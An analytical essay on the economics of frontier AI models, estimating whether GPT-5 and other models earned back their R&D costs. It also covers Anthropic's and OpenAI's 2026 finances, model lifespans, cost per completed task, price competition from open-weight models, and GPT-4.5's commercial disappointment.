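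FutureSearch attributes the rise in that margin to enterprise deals and customers' use of cheaper, older models. The newest models didn't become more profitable to run. The price of a given level of ability was falling five- to tenfold a year, but the cost of answering a question with a frontier model rose because reasoning models produce far more tokens per answer. A model may therefore earn its best margins after a newer one has replaced it as the flagship.

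The R&D estimate also needs two corrections, but they nearly cancel. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that spending was growing 2.3-fold a year and assigned 35% of their $15 billion total for 2025 to the period between o3 and GPT-5. Steady growth at that rate gives only about 29%, or $4.3 billion, because the period falls mostly in the first half of the year. But OpenAI's leaked accounts show $19.2 billion of R&D for the year, and 29% of that is $5.5 billion. So $5 billion remains a reasonable figure for what OpenAI spent in those months.

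| Assumption | Cost charged to GPT-5 ($ billion) | Gross profit per month ($ billion) | Payback (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues' figures, constant profit | 5.0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| The same, with profit tripling yearly | 5.0 | 0.50 at launch | 7 |
| R&D total from OpenAI's accounts | 5.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Gross margin of 25% | 5.0 | 0.38 | 13 |
| Gross margin of 45% | 5.0 | 0.68 | 7 |
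| Free use counted as marketing | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Microsoft's 20% of revenue deducted | 5.0 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Final training run only | under 0.4 | 0.50 | under 1 |

The margins of 25% and 45% are the ends of Sevilla and colleagues' 90% confidence interval. The researchers wanted to know whether a model makes a profit, so they left out Microsoft's share of revenue, which determines who gets that profit. The deduction matters a lot to OpenAI, which has to pay for the next model out of what it keeps. Microsoft also passes some revenue back to OpenAI, so 25 months is probably too pessimistic.

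Counting only the final training run as GPT-5's cost changes the answer most. That run probably cost less than GPT-4.5's, which cost about $374 million, and GPT-5 would have earned back that much within a month. But OpenAI couldn't have done the run without the earlier experiments, so the run alone is a poor measure of what the model cost. People who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether the model was profitable, because they count different costs as part of it.

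Some of the R&D also benefits later models. Suppose 40% of the R&D in each four-month period benefits the model after next. Then $2 billion of GPT-5's $5 billion would count toward a later model's cost instead. But 40% of what OpenAI spent in the preceding period, or about $1.5 billion, would count toward GPT-5's cost, which would therefore fall only to about $4.5 billion. Reallocating R&D this way makes a big difference only if spending is growing much faster than 2.3-fold a year, or if the research for GPT-5 was unusually reusable.

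Crediting GPT-5 with the whole bundle's gross profit is also questionable. Many subscribers would have kept paying for ChatGPT for a while if OpenAI had only offered o3 and GPT-4o, so some of the $2 billion would have come in without GPT-5. But without it, customers would probably have drifted to Gemini and Claude, and GPT-5 continued to bring in money after December. For a lab deciding whether to train a model, the relevant return is the difference between its profits with and without the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can observe that difference for GPT-5.

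### What Anthropic's accounts add

Using a whole company's accounts avoids the problem of dividing R&D among models. If a lab's R&D is growing and its gross profit covers all of its current R&D, including work on unreleased models, the lab must be earning more than a dollar of gross profit for each dollar of earlier R&D. In the formula, k equals g for a company that breaks even.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid for practically all of its current research as well as the models they used. The company had its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Its operating loss over the nine months was about $1.3 billion, less than 4% of revenue. Sacra reports that this loss includes about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, and that operations brought in $6.6 billion of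 cash over the same months, after using up $2 billion a year earlier.

In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, including compute for research. Inference was only part of that spending, so the gross margin was at least 52% before subtracting other direct costs, such as the cloud marketplaces' cut. In December 2025 Anthropic was projecting a gross margin of only about 40%, according to Sevilla and colleagues.

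A rough way to apply Amodei's argument to real companies is to compare each year's gross profit with the previous year's R&D:

- OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was about $4.3 billion, or 55% of the $7.8 billion it spent on R&D in 2024. If free use counts as marketing, the figure is about 110%.
- Anthropic's gross profit in 2025 was about $1.7 billion, using Epoch AI's split of its costs. That is close to its entire compute bill for 2024, which was about $1.8 billion, though researchers' pay would add to the cost.
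- Anthropic had about $14.5 billion left in the first nine months of 2026 after paying for all of its compute. If cloud marketplaces kept a fifth of the price on half of its sales, about $11 billion remained. Everything it spent in 2025 apart from inference came to roughly $7.5 billion on Epoch AI's breakdown, so it had earned that back about one and a half times by September.

The last comparison is deliberately unfavourable to Anthropic, since it counts all 2026 compute as inference and all 2025 staff and office costs as R&D. But it favours Anthropic in one respect, because much of the 2026 revenue came from models that Anthropic finished in 2026, partly with 2026 money.

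Amodei gives a reason to be careful with a single profitable quarter. In his conversation with Patel, he described a lab that rents $100 billion of compute a year and uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The lab makes $50 billion after paying for all its compute. A lab covers its compute bill when its gross margin is higher than the share of compute it uses for R&D, and here the margin is 67% and the share is 50%.

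But a lab has to reserve compute before it knows how much its customers will use. If demand is higher than expected, the lab moves chips from research to inference, and its profit rises partly because it is doing less research. Unless outsiders know how compute was split between the two, they can't tell how much of Anthropic's financial improvement in early 2026 came from models earning more and how much came from research getting less compute.

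Company-wide results can't show that any particular model earned back its cost, because profits from one very successful model, perhaps Claude Opus 4.5, could have covered the losses on several others.

### How long models last

OpenAI replaced GPT-5 quickly, partly because of competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and OpenAI reportedly declared a "code red" to get GPT-5.2 out. By contrast, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of model performance, for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

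The major labs are also releasing frontier models more often. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, calculates that together they released one every 38 days in 2023, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days in the first part of 2026.

These figures don't directly measure how long a model remains its company's leading product. A lab can keep selling its flagship after a rival overtakes it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The gap between releases across all labs would also shorten if more labs released models, even if each lab kept to its old schedule. A model could therefore top an index for only seven weeks but remain its company's leading product for four months.

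Data on which models customers use are more relevant to payback. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Fast sales growth raises that share, because newer models are on sale when the company has more customers. Still, a Claude model that hasn't paid for itself within about six months has to do so from a small part of the company's sales.

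An investor report summarized in Axios' *AI models' supersonic progress, in 120 slides* (2025) put the useful life of a frontier model at 6 to 12 months. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that individual models keep from under 10% to about 40% of their customers to the fifth month, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary software. A customer who switches from one Claude model to a newer one counts as lost to the old model but not to Anthropic, so a lab's own retention could be much higher.

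Scientists also seem to be switching models more quickly. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers published between 2018 and 2025, and separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it.

A shorter tenure makes payback harder for a model whose development is already paid for, because the model has less time to earn. Across a series of models, the effect depends on how the cost of each one changes. Suppose a lab spends $1.25 billion a month on R&D and earns $0.5 billion a month in gross profit. If it releases a model every four months, each costs $5 billion and earns $2 billion. If it releases one every eight months, each costs $10 billion and earns $4 billion. Models recover 40% of their cost in both cases. GPT-5's four-month tenure therefore explains less of its shortfall than it first appears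 to, since OpenAI would have kept spending on research during a longer one.

Competition does more damage when it lowers the prices a lab can charge. In August 2024, less than three months after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI cut the model's price by half for input tokens and by a third for output tokens. FutureSearch attributed the cut to competition from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. By its estimates, GPT-4o cost as much to run as before, so the gross profit on a typical request fell by about 60%. With the same number of requests, the model would have taken two and a half times as long to earn back its cost.

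But volume rose. FutureSearch had estimated that OpenAI's sales to developers were running at about $500 million a year in mid-2024 and expected them to keep falling because of the price cuts. A year later they were about $3.3 billion. FutureSearch now says that its forecast was wrong and that it mistook a snapshot for a trend. The GPT-5 estimate also covers a short period, four months at one lab.

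Dubach's main objection to Amodei's argument is that a $10 billion model may never earn its expected return if an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matches it six months later. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. A model that needs 7 to 10 months to earn back its cost would have to earn much of its profit after customers could get similar performance elsewhere for little more than the cost of running it.

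How long a model stays current also depends on how much money is going into training, because a model is replaced when its maker or a rival pays to develop a better one. If investors stopped funding new frontier models at every lab, existing models would stay current for longer and have more time to earn back their cost. A lab that cut its training budget while the others kept spending would not get this benefit.

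## What a lead over rival models is worth

In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price per token of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and planned to release its weights soon. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Opus at 58 and Kimi at 55 on its index of model ability. If customers will pay double for those three points, the revenue from a small lead can fund a lot of training. If they won't, a lab that spends billions to get slightly ahead must still charge close to what its rivals do.

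### Cost per completed task

Customers want finished work, and a cheap model that often fails can cost more than its price suggests. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the last, it needs 1/p attempts on average. Therefore:

**cost per completed task = price per attempt ÷ p**

Suppose the leading model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so each completed task costs $1.11 on average. A rival that costs 25 cents per attempt is cheaper per completed task unless its success rate falls below 22.5%, a quarter of the leader's. Measured by cost per completed task, a small lead supports only a small premium. A model that succeeds 90% of the time is worth only 6% more per attempt than one that succeeds 85% of the time.

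Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the financial data company PitchBook, uses this formula but writes that a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries "is not cheaper". This is wrong, because the three tries together cost three quarters as much as one try with the expensive model. In Rolfes's own table, the cheap models cost less when buyers pay only for tokens, so the argument for the expensive model depends on what failures cost the buyer.

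If each failed attempt costs F to find and repair, the formula becomes:

**cost per completed task = (price per attempt + F × (1 − p)) ÷ p**

Rolfes considers a task in which an agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000, and sets F, the added cost of a failed attempt, at $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, which brings the average cost of a completed task to $2.56. The average is $5.83 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which costs $0.13 per attempt but succeeds only 75% of the time.

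The ranking depends on those assumed success rates. Muse Spark would cost the same as Opus if it succeeded 87.6% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2.62 at an assumed 88%, slightly more than Opus, but at 90% it would cost $2.18, less than Opus.

The same formula gives the most that a leading model can charge before buyers do better with a rival. If the leader succeeds with probability p₁ and the rival with p₂:

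**highest price per attempt = rival's price × p₁ ÷ p₂ + F × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ p₂**

The table applies this to a leader with a 90% success rate and a rival that charges Muse Spark's 13 cents.

| Leader's advantage | Failures cost nothing | $1 per failure | $17 per failure | $100 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $0.13 | $0.14 | $0.32 | $1.25 |
| 5 percentage points | $0.13 | $0.19 | $1.13 | $6.02 |
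| 15 percentage points | $0.15 | $0.35 | $3.55 | $20.15 |

A five-point lead is worth almost nothing when failures cost nothing, but it can justify charging nine times the rival's price when each failure costs $17. Rolfes estimates that a failure costs almost nothing in drafting and internal search, but hundreds of dollars when a wrong answer reaches a customer or a regulator. Anything that makes mistakes cheaper to catch, such as automatic tests for code, reduces the value of a lead.

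Retrying also helps less than the formulas assume, because a model that misreads a task once will often misread it again. Some tasks are beyond the cheaper model, however low its price. If only one model can do a job, the main limit on its price is what a person would charge for the same work.

### Price gaps

Rolfes collected list prices in July 2026, and Willison listed prices for three newer models in October. The last column shows what Rolfes's example task would cost at these prices.

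| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Price per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (limited release) | July | $10 | $50 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $5 | $30 | $0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | $5 | $25 | $0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | July | $2 | $12 | $0.26 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | $1.25 | $4.25 | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | $4 | $20 | $0.48 |
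| GPT-6.1 Sol | October | $2 | $10 | $0.24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight from November) | October | $2 | $10 | $0.24 |

Kimi was unusually expensive for an open-weight model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. They are cheaper partly because the companies that run them compete with each other. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) counted 16 companies selling access to the open model DeepSeek-V3 and only two selling GPT-5. Moonshot had no such competition in October because it hadn't yet published Kimi's weights.

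Premium models also became cheaper. Between July and October, the price of Anthropic's Opus models fell 20%, and OpenAI's Sol models fell 60% for input and 67% for output. Sol may now be a lower tier in OpenAI's range, since the company also sells Astra now. Rolfes had written in July that a cut of 15% or more to either lab's flagship by the end of August would mean a price war.

As with GPT-4o in 2024, the price cut to Opus reduced gross profit per output token by a larger percentage than it reduced the price. Rolfes estimates that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 to run per million output tokens. If Opus costs $7, its gross profit per million fell 28%, from $18 at the July price to $13 at the October price, and would be $3 at Kimi's price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price cut raises the number of tokens sold by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If that held for a halving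 of Opus's price, revenue would barely change but gross profit would fall by about half.

### Shares of use and spending

The best public data on how customers choose come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Nagle and Yue studied it from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took 96% of the spending. Their price was roughly six times that of open models, which scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science.

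Open models then overtook closed ones in token volume. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts their share of OpenRouter tokens at 69% in June 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that their share reached 56% in August on a similar service run by the software company Vercel.

Closed models probably still received most of the spending. If their tokens cost six times as much as open models' tokens, as they did in 2025, a 31% share of tokens would bring in about 73% of spending. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on OpenRouter by spending, at about $25 million a month, but about fourth by tokens, according to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026). Anthropic's share of tokens had fallen from about 25% to 12% in a year.

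Closed models can lose share without losing customers. Weekly volume on the marketplace rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), mostly because of agents that call a model many times to finish one task. Even if closed models handled only a fifth of that volume, they would process more than ten times as many tokens as a year earlier. Much of the growth in the use of open models could therefore be work that nobody would have paid frontier prices for.

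Customers also pay much more for ability in some kinds of work than in others. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while much weaker models dominated translation and role-play. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), open models will take more repetitive automation work, while closed labs may stay ahead on harder work by training on feedback from their own users.

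Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of model use in 2025, and its customers can switch models more easily than most. The $25 million a month for Opus 4.6 is small next to Anthropic's revenue, which averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales in 2026 give some idea of what a lead is worth across a whole company. In the second quarter, when Claude led in coding, Anthropic's revenue grew 147% and OpenAI's grew 18%, which raised Anthropic's share of their combined revenue from 45% to 63%.

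In the third quarter, several Claude models were unpopular and OpenAI's Astra was strong. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data also put some people off its Fable model. But Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, against almost 50% for OpenAI, and its share of the two companies' combined revenue stayed at 63%. If Anthropic's monthly sales were flat over the summer, as Blodget estimated, it finished September at about $68 billion annualized against OpenAI's $50 billion, which is still 58% of the combined total.

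OpenAI's annualized revenue then stalled at about $50 billion. The figure at the end of November was the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That implies a target of about $62 billion and a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month. Insiders told *The Wall Street Journal* that the weak reception of GPT-6.2 was largely to blame. Consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI had expected, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean summary of the *Journal*'s story.

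GPT-6.2 seems to have come out after October 23, because Willison was still comparing Kimi with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that day. If so, its release can't explain why growth stopped at the beginning of October.

Falling prices may explain some of it. OpenRouter customers used 39% more tokens in the four weeks to mid-November but spent almost exactly the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). If OpenAI's business customers behaved similarly, its sales could have stalled even with a popular new model. Falling token prices wouldn't explain weak consumer spending, since most paying consumers have flat subscriptions.

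Factors other than model quality could explain the third quarter too. Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. OpenAI grew almost 50% in the same months, which doesn't fit well with a general summer slump, though the season might have affected Anthropic's business customers more.

Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve more customers. It rented a lot of expensive short-term compute that quarter, which a lab with spare capacity would have had little reason to do. Moonshot more clearly had this problem in July, when it stopped accepting subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

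Sales channels also matter. OpenAI had spent a year building up its sales to businesses, and Forlini reports that annualized revenue from those customers doubled in the third quarter. Its annualized advertising revenue had reached $3 billion, and advertisers pay for ChatGPT's audience more than for its lead on coding tests. Google can put Gemini into its search engine and office software, which already have users.

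Nobody can separate these causes with data from only two companies over three quarters. The figures fit a fairly modest view of what a lead does: it brought Anthropic very fast growth, and when either lab's models disappointed users, that lab's growth slowed or stopped but its sales didn't collapse.

### How long a lead lasts

A lab can charge a premium only until customers can get similar performance elsewhere. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model lags by finding the date when a public closed model first reached the same score. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By December 3 no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

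Open models' lag at release has varied without a clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. Epoch AI's average of four months for 2026 is close to Raschka's figure. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may better predict how a model does on a customer's own work.

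A few extra weeks ahead of rivals can make a large difference to how quickly a model recovers its development cost. A hypothetical model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1.5 billion a month in gross profit while it is ahead, then $0.5 billion a month afterwards. It recovers its development cost in four months if its lead lasts three months, but takes seven months if the lead lasts only six weeks.

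Rival closed labs often catch up sooner than open ones do, but a lab can also move ahead again. By December 3 Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index Raschka used, against Kimi's 337. On Artificial Analysis's other index, Kimi's gap widened from three points in October to 11 to 12 points by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Moonshot had caught up with a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Anthropic can keep charging a premium this way, but only if it keeps paying for new models.

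### What keeps customers when the lead goes

*AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) argues that almost nothing ties customers to a particular AI lab. Most suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a developer can change models by editing two lines of code. Only customers who have had a model trained on their own data are really tied to its maker. Dubach compares the labs to airlines, which have high fixed costs and sell nearly interchangeable products. Airlines kept 0.8% of their revenue as profit between 1945 and 2000.

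Customers on OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, sometimes change models quickly. Google released its Neon model in November, and on November 30 Google's models earned more there than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). This comparison covers only one day on one marketplace.

Yet even there, Nagle and Yue found many customers using closed models when an open one was cheaper and did better on the tests. Moving all of that use to the better open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Nagle and Yue suggest that the cost of switching, trust in a brand or a lack of information could be responsible, but they can't tell which. Some customers may also avoid Chinese models, or care about qualities that the tests don't measure.

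Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those firms still used a single model for over 90% of their work. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, its customers came mainly from the previous Sonnet. A lab with loyal customers can therefore replace its own model without having to compete for those customers again each time.

Contracts probably explain only part of this loyalty. Most of Anthropic's revenue is metered, so a customer that hasn't committed to a minimum spend can send its next request to another company. Changing the software around a model takes more work. Rolfes points to the permissions that let an agent into a company's systems, the tools for managing it and the records of what it did. A firm that switches suppliers has to set these up and test them again, which could take longer than the rival's lead lasts.

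That software also lets a lab profit from cheap models. When a customer gives a task to Anthropic's or OpenAI's agent, the lab can choose which of its models does each step. It can use an expensive model for the difficult parts and a cheaper one for the rest, while the customer keeps paying the same company.

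## Large training runs that disappointed commercially

A lab can train a better model and still struggle to sell it, because larger models cost more to run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the best-documented example. OpenAI released it on February 27, 2025, told developers on April 14 that it would end their access, and did so on July 14.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI used more computing power and data for GPT-4.5 than for any of its earlier releases, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025). OpenAI did not publish the cost, but Epoch AI's middle estimate for the final training run is about $374 million. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent training Grok 4, and suggests that OpenAI probably meant GPT-4.5 to become GPT-5.

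Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, cost $2.50 and $10, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*. GPT-4.5 was therefore 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times for output.

OpenAI was frank about this in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). It described the model as "very large and compute-intensive", said that it wouldn't replace GPT-4o, and warned developers that it might not keep offering it to them. The announcement included these test results:

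| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| Knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and human testers preferred its answers in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. But o3-mini, a small and much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, clearly beat GPT-4.5 in science, mathematics and bug fixing.

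Whether those gains justified the price depends on how much a mistake costs the customer. Rolfes's example task would cost $6.30 with GPT-4.5 and $0.27 with GPT-4o. Assuming the two models succeeded as often as they did at fixing bugs, GPT-4.5 would be the better buy only if each failed attempt cost the customer more than about $25. Many programming mistakes cost more than that, but customers who face them could use o3-mini, which succeeded far more often than either model.

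OpenAI also offered GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, where subscribers pay a flat fee. It started with the $200-a-month Pro plan and planned to add the $20 Plus plan a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). At the list price for output tokens, $20 would buy about 100,000 words from GPT-4.5 and 1.5 million from GPT-4o. OpenAI's costs were presumably below its list prices, but a heavy user on the $20 plan could still have been expensive to serve. According to Quartz, Altman said the company had wanted to launch on both plans at once but was "out of GPUs" (the chips that run the models).

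When OpenAI (2025) launched GPT-4.1 in April, it said the model did as well as GPT-4.5 or better on many important tasks "at much lower cost and latency". Some developers disagreed, including one who wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API*, that they would pay more to keep GPT-4.5. Users in the same thread reported that GPT-4.5 also disappeared from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August.

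OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so the evidence that GPT-4.5 disappointed commercially is indirect. The model's quick withdrawal suggests it did, but a company short of chips might also drop a profitable model if the chips would make more money running something else. At the launch, *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* said the chip shortage might determine whether developers kept access.

### What a larger model costs to run

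As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to produce one token, and training takes about six per active parameter for each training token. Active parameters are the numbers in the model that it uses for a given token.

A lab with ten times as much compute for a training run typically makes both the model and the training dataset about 3.2 times larger (the square root of 10). The larger model then costs about 3.2 times as much to produce an answer of the same length, however small the improvement in quality.

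Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens for its existing model and spends $4 running it, for a gross profit of $6. The larger model costs about $12.65 to run. If customers will pay only 20% more for it, or $12, the lab loses about 65 cents on every million tokens. To earn the same $6, it would have to charge about $18.65.

When chips are scarce, even $18.65 per million tokens is too low, because a chip that could produce a million tokens with the old model produces only about 316,000 with the larger one. The lab would have to charge about $31.60 per million tokens to earn the same revenue from that chip. OpenAI's very high price for GPT-4.5 may have been partly meant to limit demand during the shortage.

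Reasoning models are also expensive to run because they generate so many tokens, but they can answer easy questions briefly. A larger model costs more for every token, even on easy questions.

### Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4

Meta released its smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, according to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025), so it needs about 576 billion operations per token. Epoch AI estimates that its training used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4's.

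Most of this account comes from journalists' unnamed sources. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth and that staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release, according to Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ*. The planned release slipped from April to June and then to "fall or later". Nusca (2025) notes in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

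In July, *The New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance. Teams stopped testing the model after Meta announced its new superintelligence lab, according to Analytics India Magazine's account of the story. A year later, Meta was charging developers for a different model, Muse Spark.

Behemoth never had a price, and Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so even a successful Behemoth might not have brought in much revenue directly. If the press reports are right, Behemoth also failed at an earlier stage than GPT-4.5, because Meta's staff doubted its quality before customers had to pay to run it. GPT-4.5 was good enough to release but too expensive for most uses.

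There is much less evidence that xAI's Grok 4 disappointed commercially. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $500 million to train, which makes it one of the most expensive runs with a public estimate, but a high cost doesn't show that sales fell short. xAI's parent later rented its first data centre and part of its second to Anthropic, which suggests that xAI had less use for those chips than Anthropic did. But the deal reflects demand for all of xAI's models, so it doesn't show whether Grok 4 earned back its cost.

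### Getting value from a model that is too expensive to sell

In distillation, a lab trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers to many questions, or the probabilities behind those answers. The small model gains some of the ability of the large one, called the teacher, and stays cheap to run. Meta intended Behemoth to be the large model in this process and described it as a "teacher for our new models".

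Suppose a teacher model costs $400 million to train and is never sold, but it improves a smaller model enough for the lab to charge $1 more per million tokens. The lab recovers that cost after selling 400 trillion tokens of the smaller model's output. OpenRouter's customers alone used 250 trillion tokens in one week in late November 2026, so a very small improvement in a popular model can pay for a large training run.

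Using a large model to train other models also makes its return hard to measure. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for later models, part of the return on GPT-4.5 comes from sales of those models. Epoch AI raises the same difficulty about measuring the size of a training run, since one could count the larger model's compute as part of the smaller model's training.

Labs also improve a pre-trained model by continuing to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares pre-training loss with later ability. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens.

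*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |

A much larger pre-training run raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's, while reinforcement learning raised o3's score 22 points above it with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic used different test settings for different models.

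Matching losses suggest, but don't prove, that a lab built several products on one pre-trained model. If pre-training costs $200 million and each product's later training costs $20 million, sharing one base among three products cuts the cost of each from $220 million to about $87 million.

OpenAI never sold developers a version of GPT-4.5 with reasoning training, though it wrote at launch that models like GPT-4.5 would be "an even stronger foundation for reasoning". A developer quoted by VentureBeat predicted that a reasoning version would easily beat o3. GPT-4.5's failure is therefore better evidence against selling a large model without reasoning training than against training large models at all.

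### Why GPT-5's final run was smaller

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a model with the same $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training to match its performance, which cuts the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. This is a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies between tests.

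Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5, which could in principle have produced an even better model. Post-training takes many experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model, and many good training tasks, which people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Lower running costs may also have made the smaller model attractive, though OpenAI could have distilled a larger one instead.

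The extra compute OpenAI used for experiments exceeded what it saved on the final run, so its total R&D compute still rose that year. The shift to post-training seems to have worked technically. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. The commercial result was less clear, since GPT-5 probably didn't earn back its share of R&D before OpenAI replaced it.

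However, post-training couldn't stay cheap for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training would match it in eight months, and tripling post-training after that would double the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

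OpenAI has released GPT-6 without publishing how much compute it used, so the prediction remains unconfirmed. The best indirect evidence is the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models, which its chief scientist published in November 2026 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o equalled about 14 months of progress at the old pace and two months at the new one.

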